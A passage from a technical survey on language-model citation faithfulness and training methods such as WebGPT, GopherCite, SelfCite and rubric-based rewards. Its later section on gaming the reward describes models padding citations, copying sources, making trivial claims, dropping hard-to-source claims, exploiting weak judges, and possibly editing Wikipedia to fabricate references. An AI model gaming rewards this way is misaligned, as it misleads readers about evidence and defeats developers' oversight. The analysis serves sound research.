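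Many components contribute to the model's preference for citing. Disrupting a single attention head, a part that moves information between words, removed over 60% of that preference, but no single head could restore more than about 30%. When van Dort and Heuss multiplied the output of the important components by 1.2, the model added over 90% of the citations it had missed. Multiplying it by 0.6 removed 9 of 13 citations that the model should not have made.

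These components clearly influence whether the model cites, but strengthening them did not make it better at distinguishing correct citations from spurious ones. Across the full set of simple questions, it produced more of both kinds, though the increase in spurious citations was slight. On 6,808 harder questions with several documents, the share of answers that cited exactly the right documents rose from 0.1% to 2.4%.

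The test set was narrow. The patching used only questions built on a single template, with one short document each, where the model clearly favored citing in one run and not in the other. The irrelevant documents were about different subjects, so checking for the name was enough to distinguish them from the relevant ones. A harder test would use an irrelevant document that mentions Uganda but not its capital. Van Dort and Heuss also did not trace how the model produced its answers, so their view that citing runs in parallel with answering remains a plausible inference.

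If larger models also cite by matching names, they would tend to wrongly cite the blood-pressure trial for a claim about strokes, because the word "torvadine" appears throughout that trial. This would fit the finding that research agents' bad citations mostly lead to pages on the right topic, but nobody has tested the connection.

### Does it matter if the source supports the claim?

Someone who opens the cited source and can judge it usually needs to know only whether it supports the claim. If the stroke trial found fewer strokes, it is equally good evidence whether the model took that result from the paper while answering or from its training.

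Wallat and colleagues worry about readers who cannot judge an answer for themselves. Legal and medical documents are hard to check, so people often trust an answer because it cites a reputable source. That trust makes little sense if the source did not influence the answer.

Faithfulness also keeps citations supported when the facts change. If a medical guideline lowers a recommended dose after a model's training ends, a model that relies on memory may state the old dose and cite the new guideline. In the experiment by Abbas and colleagues, Qwen2.5-14B answered with the year from its memory in 8.5% of cases when the passages gave a year 2–5 years away from it. People use retrieval largely to get information that a model doesn't already have, so they most need the model to follow the document in these cases.

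Following the document is not always right, as the example of the 1967 iPhone shows. In about a quarter of all cases with the standard shift in dates, Qwen2.5-14B did better by reporting both the altered number and the one it remembered, and warning that the source might be wrong, so that a reader could investigate.

A model that post-rationalizes can also leave contrary evidence out of its answer, and deleting or altering a cited source would not reveal this. Researchers would have to add a good trial in which torvadine did not prevent strokes and see whether the model changed its conclusion.

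## Training models to cite what supports the claim

Developers can reward citations that support their claims, or that name the text the model used, rather than rewarding how a citation looks. To do this, they need a signal that they can compute many thousands of times and that a model cannot easily raise without citing better.

### Learning from people who read the quotations

Early systems relied on human judges. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) gave GPT-3 a text-only web browser with commands to search, follow links and quote from a page. The model wrote its answer from the passages it quoted, which became its references. The team first trained it to imitate about 6,000 browsing sessions by people. Then people compared about 21,500 pairs of answers, and the team trained a reward model on most of their choices. The best version wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the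 one the reward model scored highest. In 56% of comparisons, people preferred its answers to those that human demonstrators had written with the same browser.

Quotations make judging easier because checking a claim against a passage takes much less work than researching it from scratch. But Nakano and colleagues warned that their procedure encourages a model to cherry-pick references that judges will find convincing, even if those references don't fairly represent the evidence. They saw early signs of this in WebGPT, which usually accepted the assumptions in a question.

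*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a 280-billion-parameter DeepMind model. It wrote a claim followed by a quotation, and software prevented it from quoting anything that was not in the document. Raters judged whether the answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation was enough to establish it. If they needed any other information to be convinced, they had to mark the answer unsupported. The team fine-tuned the model on answers that passed both tests, trained a reward model on 33,242 comparisons, and then used reinforcement learning to raise GopherCite's scores.

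| How GopherCite answered | Factual questions: plausible and supported | Requests for explanations: plausible and supported |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, after supervised fine-tuning | 50% | 36% |
| One answer, after reinforcement learning as well | 61% | 46% |
| Best of 64 answers, after supervised fine-tuning | 80% | 58% |
| Best of 64 or 16 answers, after reinforcement learning as well | 75% | 67% |

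Each figure comes from only about 120 questions, so it could be off by about seven points. When the system declined to answer the third of questions with the lowest reward-model scores, the best results rose to about 90% and 80%.

Supported answers were not always true. On questions designed to attract common misconceptions, raters found 59% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported, but only 22% true and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, for example, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. The training was also not designed to ensure faithfulness. GopherCite had the documents in its context, but it wrote the claim first and then chose a quotation to fit.

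### Fine-tuning on chosen citations

Later projects often use a strong model instead of people to produce the examples. *LongCite* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned smaller models to cite individual sentences from long documents, using examples in which commercial models had found the relevant passages and picked out the sentences to cite. On the project's own benchmark, where GPT-4o grades the citations, the LongCite version of Llama-3.1-8B had an average citation F1, which combines recall and precision, of about 74. Meta's chat version of the same model scored 20, and GPT-4o scored 66.

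A developer can also check the examples before using them. *MedAgent-R1* (2026), which trains a medical search agent, starts with examples from a stronger model and keeps only those with a correct answer and evidence that, on average, supports the claims.

*ATTRICITE* (2026) rewards a model for agreeing with citations that nobody has checked. It shows Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, a passage from a paper with a citation missing. The model searches the Semantic Scholar catalogue and picks one paper. It makes eight attempts at each passage and earns a reward only for those that find the paper the author cited. The model can't invent references, because it must choose from search results, but it is rewarded for repeating authors' mistakes. A model trained this way on papers about opioids would earn a reward for citing the 1980 letter on hospital patients wherever an author had misused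 it. If the training passages had major citation errors at the same rate as medical papers, about one reward in twelve would go to a source that doesn't support the sentence.

### Rewards from an entailment judge

An *entailment model* is a program that estimates whether one text supports a statement, contradicts it or does neither. It can score every sentence an AI system writes, which no human rater could do during training. *Self-Correcting RAG* (2026) gives a typical formula. For an answer with L sentences u₁ to u_L and a set of retrieved passages e,

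R = (1/L) Σ maxₑ [w₁ P(e supports u) + w₂ P(neither) + w₃ P(e contradicts u)]

The weight w₃ is strongly negative to penalize contradictions. The system uses this score to search for a good answer after a user asks a question, but a developer could use the same score in training.

The formula scores each sentence by its best passage, which weakens the penalty for contradiction. Suppose a passage scores 1 if it supports the sentence, −5 if it contradicts it and 0 if it does neither. One trial supports the sentence "Torvadine lowers the risk of stroke", a second contradicts it and the wheat paper does neither. The sentence scores 1, and the second trial has no effect. Without the supporting trial, the sentence would score 0 because of the wheat paper, and the contradiction would still go unpenalized. A system could raise this score by cherry-picking evidence, as Nakano and colleagues feared.

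*MedAgent-R1* compares each claim only with the evidence the model cites for it, and rewards a correct answer only if the model's average support score passes a threshold. When a reward instead adds up separate scores, high scores on other measures can make up for poor support. In *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?* (2026), for example, a language model gives each response four scores, three for whether its parts agree with one another and one for whether the documents support its key claims. The training reward includes the average of the four, so a response that is consistent but unsupported can still earn 0.75 out of 1 on this part of the reward.

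### Citation-aware rubrics for research agents

Developers usually train search agents on questions with short answers and reward only a correct final answer. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, added a reward for the evidence along the way. Their training questions link several facts. An invented example is "In which city was the lead author of the first large trial of torvadine born?" Before training, a language model splits each question into single facts, which form a *rubric*, or checklist. A judge model then gives the agent credit for a fact if

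- the answer names the people or things involved,
- the pages that the answer cites support the fact, and
- the fact connects to the final answer, directly or through other supported facts.

Let A be 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let r be the share of facts that earn credit, divided by the highest share among several attempts at the same question. The reward is

R = 0.7A + 0.3Ar

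A correct answer with half the credit of the best attempt earns 0.85, and a wrong answer earns nothing, no matter how well the agent cites.

The team compared three versions of a 30-billion-parameter agent on questions that all three answered correctly. The rubrics had 10.1 facts on average.

| Training | Pages cited | Facts the cited pages support | Supported facts that connect to the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
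| Before reinforcement learning | 3.8 | 6.2 | 4.5 |
| Reward for right answers only | 3.5 | 5.3 | 4.0 |
| Reward for right answers and the rubric | 4.3 | 6.6 | 5.2 |

Rewarding only right answers lowered the share of supported facts from 61% to 52%. The agents in Khan and Bhuyan's planting tests had similar rewards and cited no better than their base model. Zhang and colleagues found that an agent rewarded this way learned to guess from the last few clues without checking the others. The rubric reversed the decline, but some gain was expected because this test measures what the agent was rewarded for.

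The judge compares each fact with all the cited pages together, so the reward doesn't depend on which sentence each citation is attached to. An agent that cited the stroke trial for a sentence about blood pressure and the blood-pressure trial for a sentence about strokes would get the same reward as one that cited them correctly.

*DEEPRUBRIC* scores citations claim by claim, but citation quality makes up only 20% of its reward. The rubric counts for 50%, format for 20%, and use of search for 10%. Suppose an agent adds an unsupported claim that satisfies a tenth of the rubric and lowers its citation score from 1.0 to 0.9. The agent gains 0.05 from the rubric and loses 0.02 from citations, so the training encourages the claim.

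### SelfCite: rewarding the text that made a difference

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, did without a judge. They measured how the cited text changes the probability that the model would write its statement. Let s be the statement, C all the text in the input and E the part that the model cites. The reward is the sum of two scores:

necessity = log p(s | C) − log p(s | C without E)

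sufficiency = log p(s | E) − log p(s | C)

reward = log p(s | E) − log p(s | C without E)

Necessity is high if removing the cited text makes the statement much less likely. Sufficiency is high if the cited text alone keeps it likely.

Suppose the input contains the stroke trial and the wheat paper, and the model writes that torvadine lowers the risk of stroke. With everything in the input, the statement has a log-probability of −10. If the model cites the stroke trial, the figure is −11 with only that trial and −18 without it:

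reward = −11 − (−18) = 7

The statement is about 1,100 times as likely with the trial alone as with everything else. If the model pads its answer by citing the wheat paper instead, the figure is −17.9 with only that paper and −10.1 without it:

reward = −17.9 − (−10.1) = −7.8

The reward clearly separates a needed source from an irrelevant one. Other cases are harder. The numbers in the next table are also invented.

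| What the model cites | With only the cited text | Without it | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stroke trial and the wheat paper | −11 | −18 | 7 |
| Everything in the input | −10 | −18.5 | 8.5 |
| The stroke trial, when another trial in the input reports the same result | −11 | −10.2 | −0.8 |
| The stroke trial, when the model already knows the result | −10.5 | −11 | 0.5 |
| The blood-pressure trial, which the model misreads as reporting fewer strokes | −11 | −18 | 7 |

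The last row shows how this reward differs from a measure of support. The blood-pressure trial caused the statement, so citing it accurately shows where the claim came from, but the trial doesn't support the claim. The reward is closer to a measure of faithfulness, although it has the same problem as the deletion test when sources agree or the model already knows the answer. It also measures what would make the statement likely, which is not quite the same as what produced it, so a passage that merely contains the right words could earn some reward. The planting probe might serve as an additional penalty for citing such passages, but nobody seems to have trained a model with it.

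Chuang and colleagues started with the LongCite version of Llama-3.1-8B. For each statement, the model proposed ten citations, and the program kept the one with the highest reward, leaving the statement unchanged. They used 2,000 questions to create training pairs, in which the answer with the new citations was preferred and the answer with the original ones was rejected. They trained the model on these pairs with SimPO, a variant of direct preference optimization that needs less memory.

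| Method | Citation F1 |
|---|---|
| LongCite model | 73.8 |
| Choosing the best of ten citations | 77.5 |
| Preference training | 77.9 |
| Preference training, then choosing the best of ten | 79.1 |

Rewarding influence improved how well the citations supported their claims on this benchmark, as judged by GPT-4o. That makes sense when the documents contain the answer and the model mostly reads them correctly. But the preferred and rejected answers contain the same statements, so the training teaches a model to find the best source for a claim without teaching it to drop a claim that has none.

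The team's main problem was the one shown in the first two rows of the harder cases. Adding an irrelevant source to a good one doesn't lower the score, and citing everything can score highest. The team therefore excluded most citations longer than 384 tokens. The chosen citations were still slightly longer than the originals, and a model trained on them directly learned to cite more. On one set of questions, its precision fell from 77.9 to 62.9 as its average citation length rose from 84 tokens to 153. To prevent this, the team added random nearby sentences to the rejected citations until they were as long as the chosen ones. Precision then rose to 82.3. Even with this fix, using 8,000 training examples instead of 2,000 brought the long citations back and erased nearly all the gain.

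### Citing from memory by design

The methods described so far apply to models that have the documents in their input. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) tried to make a model store its sources along with the facts, so that it could cite from memory. They gave every document its own identifier, whereas Gao and colleagues used web domains in pretraining, which grouped many documents under one label.

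In one study, researchers wrote 100,000 short documents about invented people, with each fact in only one document. They continued pretraining TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on the documents, each of which included its own identifier. They then fine-tuned the model to answer questions about half of the documents and cite the right identifier, and tested it on the other half.

An identifier that appeared once, at the start or end of a document, did not work. The model seemed to connect it with the whole text rather than with individual facts. Repeating the identifier after every sentence worked much better. The model answered 88.8% of the questions correctly and cited the right document for 47.3% of those answers. But the repetition added about 80% more tokens and made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. Another method added fewer tokens by putting the identifier only at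 the end and training the model to recite the rest of the document before naming it. This method did less damage to the model but made its answers longer.

*Cite Pretrain* used real text instead of invented biographies. Huang and colleagues used document titles as identifiers and added generated exercises that linked titles to reworded facts. The table gives citation precision and recall for their 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

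| Documents | Titles added, no exercises | With exercises | GPT-4.1, given three examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 24.1 / 24.2 | 30.9 / 31.1 | 23.0 / 24.0 |
| Web pages | 8.9 / 9.0 | 29.3 / 29.5 | 0 / 0 |
| arXiv papers | 2.4 / 2.4 | 32.6 / 33.6 | 0 / 0 |
| Newly written documents | 2.4 / 2.5 | 24.4 / 25.7 | Not tested |

The comparison with GPT-4.1 is not quite fair, because software let the Qwen models produce only titles in the corpus, and the researchers had generated the web pages' titles. Restricting the models to corpus titles prevents fabricated references completely, but about two-thirds or more of the trained model's citations were still wrong.

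A model can also store an identifier without being able to use it. In a separate test on the newly written documents, the model trained with exercises named the right title for 95.2% of documents when given the complete text, but for only 54.2% of questions when it had to work from its own answer. Showing another model the same documents more often, without exercises, raised the first figure from 27.0% to 74.6% and lowered the second from 7.8% to 6.0%. Repeating a paper more often in a corpus may therefore help a model recite the paper's reference without helping it cite the paper when it should.

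Huang and colleagues also found that citing from memory worked better than retrieval with a simple keyword search, but worse than retrieval with a stronger search method. Combining memory and retrieval generally worked best. SelfCite, which cites documents already in the input, has an F1 of 79, while precision and recall from memory are around 24–34. These figures give only a rough idea of the gap because the questions differ.

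Khalifa and colleagues argue that citing from memory can be more faithful than retrieval, because the model names the document it learned the fact from. This was true by design in their corpus, where each fact had one source. In real text, a model might learn about a trial from a news report but cite the journal article. The article could be the better citation for a reader, but it would not be a faithful one.

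### How a model can game the reward

A model can raise its score by citing more, as happened in SelfCite's early training. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues' rubric method considers at most 20 cited pages. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* trained a simple grader only on surface features of citations, with no information about whether the sources existed. The grader preferred the answers of post-trained models 86% of the time, mostly because they contained more citations. No model was trained against this grader, so the test shows what such a reward would favor but not what a model would learn from it.

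An answer that copies its source gets the top score from an entailment judge, since every text supports itself. When asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite replied that they are the only fruit that wear their seeds on the outside, and quoted a page with almost the same words. The raters marked this as supported but not plausible. Menick and colleagues scored plausibility separately to catch such replies, but on requests for explanations, the reinforcement-trained model's answers still became less plausible as it had more candidates to choose from.

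A model can also make **only trivial claims**. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) gave small models one point for each reasoning sentence that agreed with the source and subtracted one for each that did not. The models learned to write correct but uninformative sentences, and the researchers had to add a penalty for those. The experiment rewarded reasoning steps, not citations, but the same incentive applies, because ten sentences such as "Torvadine is a drug" would earn ten points.

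**Dropping claims that are hard to source** raises any score that averages over claims. If eight of ten claims in an answer have support, removing the other two raises the score from 0.8 to 1. This improves the answer if both claims are false, but not if one is a true warning about a side effect for which the model found no good source. *MedAgent-R1* warns that an agent may retrieve too little to avoid having to ground its claims, or retrieve so much that something is bound to support them. Its reward for correct answers should discourage retrieving too little, but only where the expected answer includes the side-effect warning. None of these studies seems to have measured how many true and useful claims models drop because of a citation reward.

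GopherCite suggests that a model may also give a false answer that it can support with a quote instead of a true one that it can't. For example, hardly any page states that Red Bull does not give people wings, so the model had nothing to quote in support of the true answer.

**A weak judge** may pass bad citations, and training finds them. Suppose that a judge wrongly accepts 5% of unsupported claims. If a model makes eight different attempts and the judge's errors are independent, the chance that at least one bad attempt passes is

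1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 34%

Training then reinforces whatever that attempt did. Gao and colleagues saw a similar effect without training. Nearly half of the gain from choosing the best of four answers came from the judge's mistakes. Zhang and colleagues found that their judge agreed with people on 95% of 164 support decisions, but they tested it on output from an agent that had not yet trained against it. When they removed the requirement that facts connect to the answer, the agent learned to find entities that satisfied isolated facts but had nothing to do with the answer, and its accuracy on difficult web-search questions fell from 17.5% to 15.1%.

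*Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) deliberately damaged about 60% of the sourced claims in reports on 25 topics, using 19 kinds of edit, and tested judges on the results. It found that cheaper models can match the best ones when the criteria are well specified. Damaged reports are a better test than ordinary examples, but these edits came from a fixed list, and a model in training can find errors that are not on it.

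An agent with enough access could change the source it cites. Nakano and colleagues pointed out that a model able to fill in web forms might edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference, and that reinforcement learning would probably reinforce this behavior if the model ever tried it. WebGPT could not do this because it could only search and follow links.

### What the training costs, and what it has not undone

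Better citing does not usually make the answers worse. The table compares answer scores, ignoring the citations.

| Training | Compared with | Score without it | Score with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCite fine-tuning | The same questions and answers without citations | 67.6 | 69.6 |
| SelfCite preference training | The LongCite model | 69.6 | 69.8 |
| Fine-tuning on citations generated without human or commercial labels | Meta's chat model | 71.7 | 64.6 |
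| Zhang and colleagues' rubric, 30-billion-parameter agent | A reward for right answers only | 18.9 | 24.8 |
| Cite Pretrain's exercises, newly written documents | Titles without exercises | 24.8 | 31.9 |

The one clear loss occurred in an experiment by Chuang and colleagues, who think the likely cause is that they mixed no general instructions into the fine-tuning data. The balance of rewards also matters. When Zhang and colleagues raised the rubric's weight from 0.3 to 0.5 for a smaller agent, its accuracy on one test of general assistance fell from 50.2% to 42.4%. Cite Pretrain requires more computation to train because its exercises added seven times as many tokens as the original documents contained, but the trained model then answers without the long inputs that retrieval needs.

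None of these methods has been shown to undo a citing habit that a model learned in pretraining. The studies measured whether citations improved, but did not establish what caused the original faults. Ando and Harada did try to train away a preference that they attributed to Wikipedia's "citation needed" tags, with mixed results. Most of the methods also teach a model to choose among documents in its input, so a user who turns off search and asks for references from memory may still see the citing habits the model learned in pretraining.

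The experiment with corpora that differ only in their rate of mismatched citations could test this, if the post-training shared by all the models rewarded supported citations. If the models still cited differently in some situations after that training, it would have hidden the habit without removing it.
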